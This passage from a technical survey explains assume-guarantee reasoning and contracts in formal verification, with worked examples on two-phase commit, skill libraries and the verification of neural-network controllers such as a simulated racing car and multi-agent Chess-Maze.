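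Dardik and colleagues use the example of the two-phase commit protocol, in which a transaction manager coordinates several resource managers. Each resource manager reports when it is prepared to commit a transaction. If all are prepared, the transaction manager tells them to commit, and otherwise it tells them to abort. No two resource managers may disagree about the outcome. TLC, a widely used model checker that enumerates states one by one, verified the protocol for nine resource managers in nearly ten minutes, after generating over 10 million states. For ten, it had not finished after an hour and 48 million states. A compositional check of four pieces took 92 seconds and never had more than 261,002 states, and they report that regrouping the pieces made it faster still.

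Two of those four pieces came from the transaction manager, and another held the messages in transit, so the division did not follow the boundaries between the machines. The tool combines the components step by step and shrinks each intermediate result to a smaller system with the same observable behavior. This was not an assume-guarantee proof, but each smaller system works like an assumption because it stands in for the components already processed. Across their full set of distributed protocols, Dardik and colleagues describe the tool's performance only as competitive with TLC.

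Since nobody can reliably predict which approach will be faster, it makes sense to run a compositional tool and a monolithic one side by side and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice the computing time of the faster tool, but the two have to share memory.

### Proofs that have no monolithic counterpart

No one could measure a speed-up for the best-known hardware successes of the late 1990s. McMillan's liveness proof for a processor, for example, covers any number of registers and execution units, which no finite monolithic search could do. In *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (2000) consider it necessary to divide the task for designs with very large state spaces before any algorithm can be applied.

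Such proofs instead require human work, which the model checker's running time does not include. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) set out to prove that detailed hardware designs conform to simpler descriptions. They hoped that assume-guarantee reasoning would make large designs manageable but soon found that it was not an instant solution. Success depended on writing suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified models of a component's surroundings, and other modules that connect each detailed design with its simpler description. Adding either kind of module could make more of the other kind necessary, so they had to repeat the process.

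Lamport, who had worked out one of the circular rules with Abadi, came to doubt that the human work was worthwhile. In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, a paper for a 1997 symposium, he called it "rather silly" to deduce the properties of a concurrent system from those of its processes. A process is not necessarily a good unit for a proof, even though it is the obvious unit for a programmer. The automatic tools that divide a system without following its module boundaries give some support to this view.

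Newer work has automated part of what McMillan did by hand. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) studies protocols with any number of participants. The usual safety proof for such a protocol uses an invariant that implies the desired property. For a large protocol, this invariant is long and hard to find because every step of every component must preserve it.

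Dardik and Kang give each component a contract and search for a local invariant that only has to be preserved by that component's own steps. If every component fulfils its contract, the local invariants together form an invariant for the whole system. They applied the method to two-phase commit and to an industrial protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of data consistent. By their account, no existing automatic method can find an invariant for the MongoDB protocol. Their method found one semi-automatically. This is evidence that contracts can extend what can be proved, but the comparison is between automatic methods and one that had human help. Dardik and Kang claim only that the two case studies provide evidence of greater efficiency.

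### Why no speed-up is guaranteed

Immature tools are only part of the reason for the mixed results. Complexity theory also gives strong reason to think that no method of finding assumptions can always keep the computation needed for verification small.

Suppose that every safe system had an assume-guarantee proof in which each assumption was a deterministic automaton no larger than some fixed power, such as the square or cube, of the combined size of the components. Anyone given the assumptions could then confirm the proof quickly, because each check involves only one component and two assumptions. Deciding whether a composed system is safe would therefore belong to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

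But this problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. This follows from a theorem that Dexter Kozen published in 1977 about whether several finite automata accept a common string. If small assumptions always existed, NP and PSPACE would be the same class, which very few computer scientists believe. Some safe systems therefore almost certainly have no small proof of this kind.

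For richer specifications, even a single triple can be hard to check. One example is ∀CTL, a temporal logic for statements about all possible futures of a system. Without an assumption, checking a ∀CTL formula takes time proportional to the model's size times the formula's length. In 2000, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the assumption is also a ∀CTL formula, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. They also showed that for the more expressive logic ∀CTL*, even the memory needed can grow exponentially.

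An assumption can become as large as the component it replaces, as a small example shows. Let M₂ be a buffer that accepts ten bits and then returns them in the same order. M₁ sends any ten bits, keeps a copy, and raises an alarm if a returned bit differs from the copy. The property to verify is that the alarm never sounds. The interface has only four actions: send 0, send 1, return 0, and return 1.

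After M₁ has sent its ten bits, the assumption must allow the buffer to return those bits and nothing else. If the assumption could be in the same state after two different sequences, it would also allow the buffer to return one sequence when M₁ had sent the other, and the alarm could sound. It therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and with 20 bits it would need more than a million. Because M₁ depends on everything the buffer stores, the assumption can't leave any of it out, and the assume-guarantee proof takes more work than the monolithic check.

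An assumption stays small when the property depends on only a small part of the other component's state. Dardik and Kang's simplified version of two-phase commit is an example. Let M₁ be ten resource managers and M₂ the transaction manager. A resource manager that has not reported that it is prepared may still abort on its own. The transaction manager records which of the ten have reported and whether it has decided to commit or abort, so it has 2,049 reachable states.

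An assumption with 13 states is enough for the property that no two resource managers disagree. Eleven states count the reports from zero to ten, and the assumption allows a commit only when the count has reached ten. The other two states record a decision to commit, after which aborting is forbidden, or a decision to abort, after which committing is forbidden. The count can replace the full record because each resource manager reports at most once, so ten reports must come from ten different managers.

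With this assumption, checking the two premises requires searching about 125,000 states in total, compared with about 1.1 million for the monolithic check. The saving is only ninefold because the search for premise 1 still includes all ten resource managers. Saving much more would require dividing the managers as well. The weakest assumption for the same interface would have more than 1,000 states because it has to recognise a second report from the same manager, which never happens in the composed system.

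A small interface makes a small assumption more likely, because the components have fewer ways to affect one another. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that compositional methods have worked particularly well for well-structured systems with small interfaces. But the buffer has only four interface actions and needs a large assumption, while ten resource managers share 30 actions with the transaction manager and need an assumption of only 13 states. The assumption's size also depends on the property. If a resource manager could query the transaction manager about whether a particular other resource manager had reported, and the property required every answer to be correct, a count would no longer be enough. Any assumption would then need at least 1,024 states to distinguish the possible sets of prepared managers.

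## What must be rechecked when verified parts are recombined?

The measurements so far cover the time taken to verify one system from scratch. An engineer who builds several systems from the same parts also needs to know how much of the first proof still holds for the next system, because a slow first proof can be worthwhile if most of it can be reused.

In the earlier example with a ten-state assumption, premise 1 covered at most 30,000 combinations and premise 2 at most 11 million. If the engineer rewrites M₁, M₂ still satisfies the assumption, so only premise 1 needs another check. If premise 1 still holds, the new proof takes less than a three-hundredth of the work of the original. If the engineer rewrites M₂ instead, the tool has to search the 11 million combinations again and can reuse little more than the assumption.

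### Replacing, composing and completing contracts

In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) define a contract by the set of environments in which a component may have to work and the set of components that count as correct implementations. They have in mind companies such as car makers, which must integrate subsystems bought from many suppliers. They say incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use are a recurring reason that subsystems have to go back to their suppliers. With a contract, each supplier can work independently, and the car maker can reason about the assembled system before the parts exist.

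A contract C′ refines a contract C if C′ allows every environment that C allows and, in those environments, the guarantee of C′ implies the guarantee of C. Two contracts are compatible if some environment suits both together. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) shows that if C₁ and C₂ are compatible, C₁′ refines C₁, and C₂′ refines C₂, then C₁′ and C₂′ are also compatible, and their composition refines that of C₁ and C₂. An engineer can therefore swap in a component with a refined contract without looking at the rest of the system.

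*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that computes with contracts and illustrates composition with two buffers in series. The first buffer receives i and produces o, assuming i ≤ 2 and guaranteeing o ≤ i. The second receives o and produces o′, assuming o ≤ 1 and guaranteeing o′ ≤ o. The pair cannot keep the assumption i ≤ 2, because the first buffer might pass a 2 to the second, which accepts at most 1. Since o never exceeds i, assuming i ≤ 1 is enough. The composed contract then guarantees o′ ≤ i and no longer includes the internal signal o.

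If the second buffer is replaced with one that accepts any o ≤ 3 and guarantees o′ ≤ o − 1, the contract of the pair remains valid because the new buffer's contract refines the old one. A buffer that accepts only o ≤ 0.5 would not refine the old contract, however strong its output guarantee, so the tool would have to recompute the composition.

The quotient works in the other direction, deriving a missing component's contract from the contract of the whole system, as it did for the braking system's supervisor. In the example of Incer and colleagues, the system receives i ≤ 1 and must guarantee o′ ≤ 2i + 1. An existing component assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ 2i. The missing component turns o into o′. It may assume o ≤ 2, because i is at most 1, and must guarantee o′ ≤ o + 1, which keeps o′ within 2i + 1.

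In 2015, Benveniste and colleagues listed assume-guarantee contracts as having no quotient, which is the contract for a component missing from a system. Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues later gave a general formula for it in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. The missing component may assume whatever the whole system may assume, plus the existing component's guarantee. It must provide the system's guarantee and whatever the existing component assumes. The quotient is the least demanding contract that works, so it gives the missing component's builder as much freedom as possible.

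Incer and colleagues apply the quotient to a self-driving car whose controller relies on a learned object detector. Near a crosswalk with a pedestrian, the car must meet its safety requirement with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance, from 1 to 10. According to the quotient, the detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 71% at distance 5. A team could therefore substitute a newly trained detector and measure only its detection rates, without reanalysing the controller. If the requirement extended to distance 0, however, the required detection rate would be 102%. Even with perfect detection, the controller's contract guarantees a probability of only 0.958, so the team would need a better controller or a stronger proof about the existing one.

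Like the method of Narter and colleagues, Pacti loses exactness when it removes internal variables. It also cannot compose two components that feed each other if their assumptions depend on the signals they exchange, which excludes the circular cases. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024), which applies the tool to spacecraft and aircraft design, states that Pacti supports only linear inequalities. A list of such inequalities can require a gripper to stay within limits along each axis, but it cannot express an either-or condition, such as a cup being on the table or in the sink.

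### Counting the checks for a library of skills

Separately checking every sequence of six skills from a library of 50 would take roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁰ checks. Contracts can greatly reduce this number. Suppose each skill's contract specifies the states in which the skill may start and the states in which it must end. Showing that every skill meets its contract takes 50 component proofs. For each ordered pair of skills, a tool then checks whether all the end states of the first are permitted start states of the second. A skill may follow itself, so this takes at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 checks.

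Approving a sequence of six skills then means looking up its five adjacent pairs in a table. If each of the 50 skills can be followed by ten others, the table allows 50 × 10⁵ = 5 million such sequences, although nobody has checked any of them individually. Sequences of eight need no further proofs. Each new task adds only two checks, that its initial situation satisfies the first skill's assumptions and that the last skill's guarantee implies the goal.

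These are counts, not measured times. At one second each, the 2,550 checks would take less than 43 minutes, but a proof about a learned policy may take much longer. If every component proof took a day, the total would still be under two months.

Later changes to the library are cheap as well:

| Change | New component proofs | New pair checks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone retrains a skill and keeps its contract | 1 | 0 |
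| A skill receives a contract that refines the old one | 1 | 0 |
| A skill receives any other contract | 1 | up to 99 |
| Someone adds a 51st skill | 1 | up to 101 |
| Someone puts existing skills in a new order | 0 | 0 |

Refining a contract keeps the approved sequences valid without new pair checks, though repeating the checks might reveal pairs that fit now but did not before.

This depends on fixing the contracts before anyone chooses a sequence. If an engineer tailors a skill's contract to each neighbour, the skill needs a separate proof for each version, and in the worst case the 50 component proofs become 2,500.

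The contracts must also match. The skills for picking up and filling a cup fail their pair check because the second assumes an upright cup and the first does not guarantee one. The combination may still be safe, since the first skill might always leave the cup upright even though its contract does not guarantee it. The engineer can then try to prove this stronger guarantee.

A subtler mismatch arises when a later skill relies on a fact that an intermediate skill's contract does not mention. Suppose the robot picks up the cup, opens a tap and fills the cup. The skill that opens the tap guarantees only that the tap is open, so the table does not allow filling to come next, even if the robot held the cup upright throughout. One remedy is to give the tap skill a second contract guaranteeing that if the cup is upright at the start, it is upright at the end. The contracts of the skills in between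 must then cover every fact that later skills may need. If each skill ended up with four contracts, there would be 200 component proofs and up to 40,000 pairs to check. That is still far fewer than the number of sequences, but the count now grows with the number of facts that must be preserved.

### A new requirement

The table of pairs is useful for a new task only if the task's property follows from the guarantees already proved. A different goal for the final state may need no new proof. But if a customer requires that the robot's arm never exceed a certain speed, each of the 50 skills that the customer intends to use needs a new proof, because the existing guarantees describe where a skill ends, not how fast the arm moves on the way. If each skill stays within the limit from every permitted start state, the pairs need no new checks.

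Other requirements apply to a whole sequence. Suppose a sequence of six skills may use at most 60% of the battery. If a new proof shows that every skill uses at most 10%, all sequences of six satisfy the requirement. If one skill may use up to 30%, whether a sequence satisfies it depends on the other five skills, so someone has to add up the six figures for each proposed sequence. The addition is easy, but the table of pairs can no longer replace it.

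A new requirement can also conflict with an old one. In *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Mavridou, Katis and colleagues study whether any component could satisfy a given contract, a property called realizability. One example is a liquid mixer controller with 12 requirements. It must immediately open valve 0 when someone presses the start button while the liquid is below the first level, and immediately close valve 0 when someone presses the emergency button. A controller can satisfy either requirement alone, but not both if someone presses the two buttons at once while the liquid is below the first level.

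Checking the two requirements separately would miss the conflict, because they control the same valve. Mavridou and colleagues therefore group requirements that share an output and check each group separately. The mixer's 12 requirements fall into six groups, one of which contains the three requirements for valve 0. Adding a fourth requirement for that valve means rechecking those four together, but the other nine don't need to be rechecked. In their evaluation on industrial case studies, this grouping made the analysis faster and let it handle larger specifications.

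Checking the groups separately gives the same result as checking the combined contract if the groups share no outputs and have the same assumption, which must depend only on the inputs. If their assumptions differ, separate checks could reject a contract that some component can satisfy. Suppose one group assumes i > 0 and another assumes i < 3. When i = 5, the first group must still meet its guarantee when checked separately, but the combined contract requires nothing because the second assumption is false.

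### Assumptions that carry over

People who write contracts for a library can choose assumptions that suit many partners, but an algorithm that searches for an assumption usually has only one partner and one property. In the channel example, L* stopped at a two-state assumption because Output satisfied it. That assumption rejects Output′, which is equally acceptable. A failed check against an old assumption may therefore mean only that the search has to start again.

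An engineer can compute a component's weakest assumption once and check every alternative partner against it, so 20 partners on the same interface require one computation and 20 checks. The algorithm of Giannakopoulou and colleagues also detects components that violate the property in every environment, such as one with a thread that uses a shared variable without taking the lock. The engineer can discard these before trying any partner.

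A weakest assumption applies to only one property. A partner that takes the lock and never releases it satisfies Writer's assumption for mutual exclusion. But if the engineer also requires Writer to update its variable eventually, the system with that partner violates the new requirement. The engineer therefore needs a separate assumption for the new property and has to check every partner against it.

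The same problem arises when one program goes through many versions. Model checking each version from scratch takes too many resources to be practical, according to He, Mao and Wang in *Learning-based Assume-Guarantee Regression Verification*, so they reuse the assumptions from earlier versions. However, a change to the program may invalidate an assumption. To reuse as much as possible, they run a separate learner for each of the logical formulas that describe a component. An update seldom changes all the formulas, so what the learners learned about the unchanged ones remains useful.

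Tran, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for assume-guarantee regression verification of evolving software*, object that this method may have to regenerate assumptions after even a small change to a component. They generate "local weakest" assumptions, which are meant to suit more of the later versions but need not be the most permissive possible. Permissive assumptions may take longer to find, so the extra effort makes most sense for programs that will change often.

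### Products assembled from features

Software companies face a version of the library problem when they sell many products built from the same features. Wang (2005), in *A Modular Model Checking Algorithm for Cyclic Feature Compositions*, uses the example of an email program with a base component that sends messages, to which developers add features such as encryption, forwarding and automatic replies. Twenty optional features give more than a million possible selections, not counting the different ways to connect them. Features run one after another, as skills do, with control passing from a final state of one to the initial state of the next.

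Suppose every product must eventually encrypt each email that a user composes. Encryption happens outside the composing feature, so analysing that feature alone cannot show whether a product meets this requirement. The analysis can, however, produce an obligation for the rest of the product that an encryption step must follow. A product meets this obligation if the encryption feature always comes next, but not if the email goes straight to sending. Developers would analyse the composing feature once for this property and then check only the obligation in each product. Wang's models also distinguish the user's choices from facts about an email, such as whether it is encrypted, that may persist from one feature to the next. These facts have the same role as the upright cup.

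Connections between features may form loops, as when forwarding an email leads back to composing one. An earlier method by Blundell and colleagues could not handle such loops. Wang replaces the features with a smaller abstract state machine that keeps only the information relevant to the property, runs a modified model checker on it, and proves that the method is sound. The abstraction makes each check smaller, but the last step must still be repeated for each product because it depends on how that product's features are connected. If that step took one second, checking a million products would take about 12 days, and each additional optional feature would double the time.

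## How are contracts proved for learned skills?

The 50 component proofs may take by far the most work of the 2,550 checks for a library of 50 skills. Each must prove what a policy does from every permitted start state, and the policy is usually a neural network, whose output can change unexpectedly after a small change in its input.

### Start sets and end sets

As in the example of the cup, a skill affects the next one only through the state it leaves behind. The assumption in the triple therefore becomes a set of start states, S, and the guarantee becomes a set of end states, E. For a learned skill, the contract also includes a set of safe states and a time limit. A skill fulfils its contract if, from every state in S, it reaches a state in E within the time limit and stays in the safe set on the way.

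The pair check is then E₁ ⊆ S₂, meaning the first skill's end set lies inside the second's start set. The rule resembles Hoare's chaining of preconditions and postconditions, with the safe set added because a robot that hits a wall has failed even if it ends up in the right place. The reasoning is not circular, because each skill relies only on skills that ran earlier. This holds even if the robot returns to its first skill and repeats the sequence forever.

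Suppose a robot drives down a corridor, through a doorway and onto a charging dock. Its state is its distance from the centre line in centimetres, to either side. Each skill halves this distance every second, but the uneven floor can push the robot up to 2 cm sideways in that time. If the distance is at most b now, it is at most b/2 + 2 a second later. These are the contracts, with each set given as a maximum distance:

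| Skill | Duration | Start set | Safe set | End set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 seconds | 40 cm | 50 cm | 13 cm |
| Doorway | 1 second | 10 cm | 15 cm | 7 cm |
| Dock | 1 second | 8 cm | 12 cm | 6 cm |

The component proofs are simple arithmetic. In the corridor, a distance of at most 40 cm from the centre line shrinks to at most 22 cm and then to at most 13 cm. The contracts for Doorway and Dock are compatible, because Doorway guarantees a distance of at most 7 cm and the proof for Dock covers 8 cm. The contracts for Corridor and Doorway are incompatible, because Corridor may stop 13 cm from the centre line and the proof for Doorway covers only 10 cm.

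One repair is to retrain Corridor. If the new policy removes three quarters of the distance each second, 40 cm shrinks to 12 cm and then to 5 cm, which fits. The new contract has the same start set and a smaller end set, so it refines the old one, and all sequences that already used Corridor remain valid.

The other repair is to leave both policies alone and prove Doorway from a larger start set. From 13 cm, the robot stays within the safe set and ends at most 8.5 cm from the centre line. The first pair now fits, but the second no longer does, because Dock accepts only 8 cm. Running Doorway for another second would reduce this maximum to 6.25 cm, if the task allows it. No proof about Doorway would help if Corridor could stop 16 cm from the centre line, because the robot would already be outside Doorway's safe set.

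### A proof for any sequence of track segments

A neural network has no formula as simple as b/2 + 2, so a tool has to calculate the bounds. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, did this for a simulated model of a small racing car, the F1/10. They built tracks from five types of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The car must always reach the end of its segment without hitting a wall.

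The car's state consists of four numbers, two for its position and one each for its heading and speed. The controllers receive the distances to the nearest walls along 21 laser rays, rather than this state, and choose a steering angle ten times a second. Each controller has two layers of 64 neurons. Ivanov and colleagues trained one for each kind of right turn, mirrored them for left turns, and used the 90-degree controller on straights as well.

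All five segment types have the same start set, a box about 8 cm wide and 24 cm long on a track 1.5 metres wide. The car's heading may vary by only about a third of a degree, and its speed must be 2.4 metres per second. The end set is the corresponding box at the end of the segment, so any segment can follow any other.

A program found these boxes by simulating the car from random states in a candidate start set and enlarging the end set whenever a run finished outside it. Enlarging an end set also enlarged the start set for the next segment, so the program repeated the process until the boxes agreed with all the test runs. The search failed if a box had to include a state from which the car had crashed. The boxes found this way were only candidates, and the verification tool then had to prove the contracts.

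For the proof, the tool starts with the whole start set and calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in a moment later. It repeats this until the car has reached the end of the segment. The contract holds if the calculated sets never touch a wall and finish inside the end set. Because each calculated set is slightly too large, the proof is sound, but the errors accumulate and can make it fail for a safe controller. Ivanov and colleagues kept the errors small by dividing the start set for each turn into 1,000 pieces and verifying each piece separately:

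| Segment | Pieces | Average hours per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 5.80 |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 7.08 |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.22 |
| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 11.41 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 0.93 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 0.04 |

The turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each piece occupied one core. The neural networks accounted for about 5% of this time. The time depended mostly on the number of cases, which grows whenever a laser ray might hit either of two walls and the calculation splits in two.

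The size of the start set also had a large effect. The car travels 24 cm between steering decisions, so it may notice a new segment up to 24 cm late. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, the four turns needed only 20 pieces each and about 208 hours in total, roughly 175 times less than with the delay included.

In return, the proof covers every track made of these segments. None of the almost ten million sequences of ten segments needs a new component proof. Straights can be any length above a minimum, because the proof shows that the car keeps returning to a small set of states as it drives.

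These component proofs are not fully independent, because the car has to predict which type of segment it is in. Further small networks make this prediction from the laser distances, and they can be wrong, for example when a sharp turn is still too far away to distinguish from a straight. The proof for each segment therefore covers the whole controller, including mistaken predictions and whichever steering network the car then uses. If an engineer retrained the network for sharp turns, the proofs for other segments might no longer hold. A sixth type of segment would require new prediction networks and probably six new proofs. Replacing one skill takes a single new component proof only if the robot always selects the right skill.

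The experiment does not show how much time the contracts saved. Ivanov and colleagues report that existing tools could not verify such tracks as a whole, so there is no whole-track verification time for comparison. They tried to train a single network on one complete track, but it never finished a lap safely, even with 256 neurons per layer.

### Later proofs about neural controllers

Research since 2021 has extended these proofs in two directions, one of which is the composition of skills. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) searches for verified ways to run a finite set of trained controllers in sequence to complete a task written in temporal logic. For systems that behave partly at random, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains a network for each step of a task and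 proves a guarantee about the whole task.

Mandal (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, uses a related idea to prove that the controller of a simulated spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. The proof uses certificates, which are functions of the state with properties that a tool can check. For instance, a certificate's value may have to fall at every step until the spacecraft reaches its goal. Finding one certificate for a complicated system is difficult, so Mandal uses a sequence of simpler ones and checks them together with verification tools for neural networks.

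*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) divides the proof for a single skill by separating a neural controller from the system it controls. The usual proof checks that every combined step of the two preserves an invariant. This method splits that check by finding a "bridge", a condition that describes what the controller's choice guarantees. One check shows that the controller establishes the bridge whenever the invariant holds, and another shows that the system then preserves the invariant. Checking the two separately scaled much better than checking the combined step. Like any assumption, the bridge saves work only if it is simple.

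*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* splits the verification of one network into smaller problems, because verifying a large network takes a lot of memory. Splitting a proof this way can reduce the computing resources needed for each of the 50 component proofs, but it does not change the number of proofs a library needs.

### Working out what each skill must achieve

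So far, the engineer or a program has chosen the contracts skill by skill. But a task may not need every skill to be equally good, and it may not need some of them at all. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) derives the requirements for the skills from the requirement for the task.

The main example is a labyrinth of rooms, some of which contain lava. The robot must get from one corner to another with probability at least 0.95. Each of its 12 skills crosses one part of the labyrinth and has a start set, an end set and a time limit. The end set of one skill must lie either entirely inside the start set of another or entirely outside it. Corridor and Doorway would not qualify, because Corridor sometimes stops inside Doorway's start set and sometimes outside it.

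This condition lets a small map replace the labyrinth. Each point on the map stands for all the states from which the same skills can start. Each skill leads from one point to another with some probability p and to failure otherwise. Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill succeeds with at least its probability p from every state where it can start, the robot completes the task at least as often as the map predicts. An optimisation program can then search for the lowest values of p that still satisfy the task requirement.

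In the experiment, the program first chose the shortest route, which passes through the lava rooms and uses four skills. The robot sometimes slipped, so 10% of its actions had the effect of a different action. The program required a success probability of 0.97 for one lava room, but the skill for that room had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The program put this value into the map, recalculated, and switched to a longer route that avoids the lava. This route uses five skills, and the program required 0.99 from each. The skills reached this level, and the estimated success rate for the task rose above 0.95.

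The theorem relating the skills to the task is proved, but each skill's success rate is estimated statistically. Neary and colleagues ran each skill 300 times from random states in its start set and counted the successes. This estimates the average success rate, while the theorem requires a minimum that holds from every start state. Suppose a skill always fails from 1% of its start states and always succeeds from the rest. Its average success rate is 0.99 even though its minimum is 0. If the previous skill usually stopped in that 1%, the composed system would usually fail. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, especially when the start set is infinite. In the labyrinth, the map's predictions still closely matched the measured success rates.

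The first version of the labyrinth had 1,600 states. Training all the necessary skills in it took fewer than two million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because they gave their method the start and end sets in advance. The step counts also leave out the test runs. In a second version, the robot rolled a ball through a labyrinth with continuous positions and speeds, so the state consisted of four numbers, as it did for the racing car.

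Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, testing whether the results for individual skills carry over to new tasks. They also trained skills that receive only images of the robot's immediate surroundings. In one experiment, they reused trained skills in a new environment, and the program correctly predicted that the new combination would satisfy its requirement, without any training or testing in that environment. A library of contracts is meant to save this kind of work, but the prediction was based on estimates, not proofs. It also depends on the new environment affecting each skill as the old one did.

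Testing alone provides weaker evidence than proof. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), contrasts verification with falsification, a search for a run that violates the specification. Falsification is good at finding mistakes, but failing to find one does not guarantee that the system meets its specification.

### Repairing a specification during training

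A skill may be impossible to learn because its start or end set is badly chosen. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, give an example with nine rooms, where the robot must pass through a middle region to reach the goal. Part of that region is a trap it cannot escape. Entering the trap satisfies the first skill's specification but makes the second skill fail. Their program, AutoSpec, uses the failed runs to remove the trap from the region, much as the first repair made Corridor end closer to the centre line.

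AutoSpec represents a task as a graph in which each point is a set of states and each arrow is a skill. If a skill succeeds too rarely, the program tries four changes in order:

1. It shrinks the end set to the part that the robot has managed to reach and removes states that led to accidents from the safe set.
2. It adds an intermediate point, so that two shorter skills replace one long one.
3. It removes start states from which the skill failed.
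4. It looks for another route to the same end set.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the original one. The proof covers only the specifications, and the program still estimates from training whether a policy succeeds often enough.

The AutoSpec paper calls this process refinement, but the third change does not refine the skill's contract, because it excludes start states that the old contract accepted. The preceding skill must then end in the smaller set. After a successful change, AutoSpec has the learning algorithm retrain policies for the whole graph, so evidence from before the change may no longer apply. Retraining everything makes sense while the task is new, but it would mean a lot of repeated work for a library that many tasks already use.

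### Learning beside other components

When learned components must run at the same time, a set of start states is not enough to describe what one needs from another. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of nine road junctions in a three-by-three grid. Each junction's traffic lights have a controller, which must keep congestion there below a limit. Traffic at each junction depends on the neighbouring junctions, so each controller relies on its neighbours to keep their own congestion down.

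Kazemi and colleagues train each controller in a game against an opponent that takes the place of its neighbours. The opponent may send the worst traffic the assumption allows, and the controller learns to fulfil its guarantee as often as possible despite this. The resulting policy therefore does not depend on how the neighbours are programmed. The method also avoids a common difficulty in training several agents together, where each must adapt to others that are still changing.

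The assumptions are circular, and Kazemi and colleagues justify them by induction on time, as in the earlier examples. The induction requires all junctions to start below the limit. For more general goals, a small automaton tracks each component's progress. The neighbours need the current state of this automaton, but not the component's exact state. For example, a robot would need another robot's mission and current area, but not its precise position or speed.

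The success probabilities from the separate games combine into a lower bound for the whole system. The bound is proved for exact probabilities, but the learning algorithm approximates them from simulated runs, so in practice each component's guarantee is an estimate. The theory assumes that every component has finitely many states. The opponent chooses a state for each neighbour at every step, so with four neighbours of ten states each, it has 10,000 options per step.

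Identical components need to be trained only once. If all junctions have the same model, one policy works for all of them, and a new junction should need no further training as long as its neighbours affect it in the same way. This kind of reuse extends a system with copies of a component but does not combine different skills in a new order.

### Contracts for a team of different agents

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) combines sequential skills with teams, using the contract theory of Benveniste and colleagues. Its main example, Chess-Maze, has a king, a knight and a rook that move as in chess. The pieces must press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Some gates open only while pieces stand on two plates at once.

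An automaton describes the team's task as a series of events, such as pressing the yellow plate. The same event may occur more than once, and each occurrence may suit a different piece. The first time, only the knight can reach the yellow plate, because it can jump over the walls. Later, the rook has to press it while the knight stands on the blue plate. Klukas and Neary therefore treat each occurrence as a separate event.

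A contract has five parts:

- a subtask, which is a set of these events
- an automaton that tracks the progress of the subtask
- a time limit for each event
- a minimum success probability for each event
- a rule for choosing the next event

The decomposition theorem states that a program can always split the team's automaton into one small automaton per event, and that composing the small automata in parallel gives exactly the same structure as the original. Each small automaton has only three states. Its event is "armed" if the team may still need it later, "active" if it can happen now, and "resolved" if the team can no longer need it.

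Suppose the team only has to press the yellow plate, then the blue plate, and then reach the throne:

| Progress of the team | Yellow | Blue | Throne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | active | armed | armed |
| Yellow pressed | resolved | active | armed |
| Blue pressed | resolved | resolved | active |
| Throne reached | resolved | resolved | resolved |

Three automata with three states each have 27 combinations, but only these four can occur. While the king is waiting to go to the throne, it needs information about the blue plate but not the yellow one, because pressing yellow does not change the king's entry from "armed".

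The proof relies on each event being active at exactly one point in the task. Every unfinished point has at least one event that is active only there, so the combined states of the small automata differ between any two points. An event can happen only when its own automaton is active, so events cannot happen in the wrong order. The theorem requires that the team can reach every point of the task and can get from every point to a single final one. Earlier methods had to propose divisions of the events among the agents and then check whether each division preserved the task.

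This theorem guarantees that completing the events in the permitted order completes the task, but not that any agent can bring the events about. That requires a policy that succeeds within the time limit, and with at least the required probability, from the worst state in its start set. Klukas and Neary define the start set as all the states in which the preceding events may leave the team. The end sets therefore always fit, and no pair of skills can fail a check as Corridor and Doorway did. But each component's own requirement becomes harder to meet, because its policy has to work from all of those states.

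The contracts do not specify which agent carries out an event, so one agent can replace another. In Chess-Maze, the training program first assigned the king to press the yellow plate at the start. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded 1% of the time and reached the throne in only 55% of attempts, although the contracts required at least 97%. The program then switched to another route and reassigned several events to different pieces. After 2.75 million steps, the estimated success rate for every event on the new route was at least 98%, and the team completed the maze in the one run that Klukas and Neary recorded.

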